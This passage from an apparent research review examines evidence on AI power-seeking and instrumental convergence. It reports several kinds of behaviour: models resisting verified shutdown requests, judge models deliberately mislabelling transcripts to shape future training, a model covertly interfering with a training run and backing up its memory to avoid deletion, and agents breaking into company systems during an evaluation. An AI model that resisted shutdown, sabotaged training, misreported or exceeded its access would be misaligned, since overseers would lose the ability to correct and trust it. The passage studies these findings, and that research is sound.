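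Across seven models and 63,000 tests, non-compliance with requests to stop was 0.8 per cent on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks, while four models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on both sets of tasks. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Many apparent refusals to stop may therefore reflect doubt about who is asking. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the opposite error, obeying 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files.

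Doubt about whether a shutdown order was genuine doesn't explain every failure to comply, because some models confirmed the signature and still kept working. In one case, Kimi K3 put off a verified shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". A judge model classified the reasons that models gave for not complying, and "the task comes first" accounted for 12 to 26 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. The stated reasons may not be the real ones.

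Changing the wording of the stop request provides a rough test of whether models resist in order to finish their tasks. One version said that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would use the model's changes, which removed the reason to finish. It produced the lowest non-compliance in all three sets, as expected if models resist for the sake of their tasks. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. But a message from a human overseer announcing an emergency halt produced a rate of 0.4 per cent in the same sessions, although it left the value of the task unchanged, so authority or urgency can apparently reduce non-compliance about as much as removing the incentive does.

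### Changing what a label would do

The clearest evidence that a stated consequence can change behaviour comes from a test that did not involve shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade whether a Claude model had followed an operator's instruction in 18 transcripts. In each one, the Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, for example when told to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

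One version of the prompt said developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Another said they would instead discourage whatever the judge labelled "compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases with the first prompt and 16.7 per cent with the second. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so the stated consequence caused the difference. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8 per cent of the time, which suggests most of its errors with the first prompt were attempts to protect the refusals.

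This resembles the protection of final goals on Bostrom's list, except that the values would belong to future models. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 called those models "future versions of me", while elsewhere it objected only that the label would discourage an AI system from refusing harmful requests. The tested models chose an action by its predicted result, as Carlsmith's definition of planning requires, but the plan had only one step and the prompt supplied the prediction. The experiment therefore tests whether a model uses such knowledge, not whether it would acquire it unaided.

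The judges could also have declined to answer. When Lynch and colleagues added a label for declining, Claude models mostly chose it, but with the first prompt several still gave the wrong label, in up to 26.7 per cent of cases. The format is therefore unlikely to explain these errors. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 per cent, mainly because the model then usually refused to give either label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent with the first prompt. This doesn't show that they are more reliable, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

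Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models also acted to preserve one another. An agent's own task gives it no obvious reason to do this. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, some behaviour that looks like instrumental self-preservation may also come from something other than instrumental reasoning.

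The other cases in Anthropic's report are demonstrations more than controlled tests. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a training run it objected to in 19 of 20 runs, and concealed this in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly. In a separate simulation, a Gemini agent told to accept shutdown gracefully wrote that it "can't risk being deleted" and backed up its memory files. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures of this kind and refined the scenarios until they found them, so we can't infer from the rates how common such failures are. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the 20 laboratory runs that it might be in a test. Without a matched version in which interference would achieve nothing, we can't tell how far the model interfered because doing so was useful.

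The same difficulty affects incidents outside simulations. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests they were interested in the test itself more than in power for its own sake.

### What a change of instructions reveals

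If a model has a goal of its own, that goal should persist when the prompt's wording changes. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested this with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios involving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. He ended each prompt with one of two short instructions. The first was to prioritize completing the objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources needed for it. The second was not to deceive, resist shutdown or behave in similar ways.

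A judge model found instrumental behaviour in 81.69 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-30B Instruct with the encouraging addition and 2.82 per cent with the forbidding one. Hoscilowicz reports no neutral version, so we can't tell how the model behaves by default or which addition changed its behaviour more. The rate fell less in the version not trained to follow instructions, from 60 to about 25 per cent.

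The large change in results when the prompt was altered is evidence against the model having a strong, stable goal that survival would serve. Much of the apparent goal seems to come from the prompt. But the additions to the prompt changed the model's instructions, not whether survival would be useful to it. A model with a weak goal of its own and a much stronger tendency to follow instructions could produce the same results. The scenarios also tested only what the model wrote, and a model that endorses a strategy in writing may not carry it out.

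Training can also change the results. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same scenarios to test released copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from different stages of its training. They studied the effect of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Because this training rewards success at tasks, one might expect it to make instrumental behaviour more common.

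The rate of instrumental answers was 25 per cent after the model was trained on example answers. It rose to 38.2 per cent after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The rate reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. The decline is better supported than the peak. Two judge models agreed on 88 per cent of the answers at the final stage but on only 55 per cent near the peak, which is hardly better than chance when about half the answers count as instrumental. Even the decline looks smaller in the raw scores, where the main judge's average fell only from 0.303 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

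In this small model, more reward for success did not steadily produce more talk of gaining power. But resources and continued operation are of little use in solving mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over to agents trained on long tasks in which power would help.

### Agents that lose track of their goals

The benefits of gaining power usually come later, so an agent has to remember why it sought the power. Carlsmith therefore includes coherent execution among his conditions, and language-model agents meet this condition inconsistently.

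In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over sessions that can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link with the model's context filling up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them. They also make an average across runs misleading, because an agent that behaves coherently in nine runs and collapses in the tenth can carry out a long plan most of the time.

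Agents can also drift towards a different goal without collapsing. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a trading simulation while under environmental pressure to pursue a different goal. Recent models resisted this pressure well. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could read its record, they often adopted its mistaken goal. The model and its original instructions were unchanged, so the agent's goal depended partly on the history it inherited.

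*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from what the agent is working with. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but loses track of what the goal applies to. For example, an agent assigned to keep one customer's database running might stop looking after databases at all if it had commitment drift. With binding drift, it might go to great lengths to protect the wrong database, which an observer could easily mistake for an attempt to keep control of something outside its task.

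Goal drift makes a long bid for power less likely, but it doesn't rule out short ones. An agent can take another team's credits within a few steps. It may also come to treat a means as its main goal, a risk that *Inherited Goal Drift* mentions. It could then keep gathering money or computing power after losing track of what they were for, like the agent that kept collecting keys when there were no chests left to open.

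According to the same paper, current agents' inability to hold on to a goal over long contexts limits the danger from deception and manipulation. Developers want agents that can work on a project for weeks without losing track of the goal, but such agents would also be better able to carry out plans their developers didn't want.
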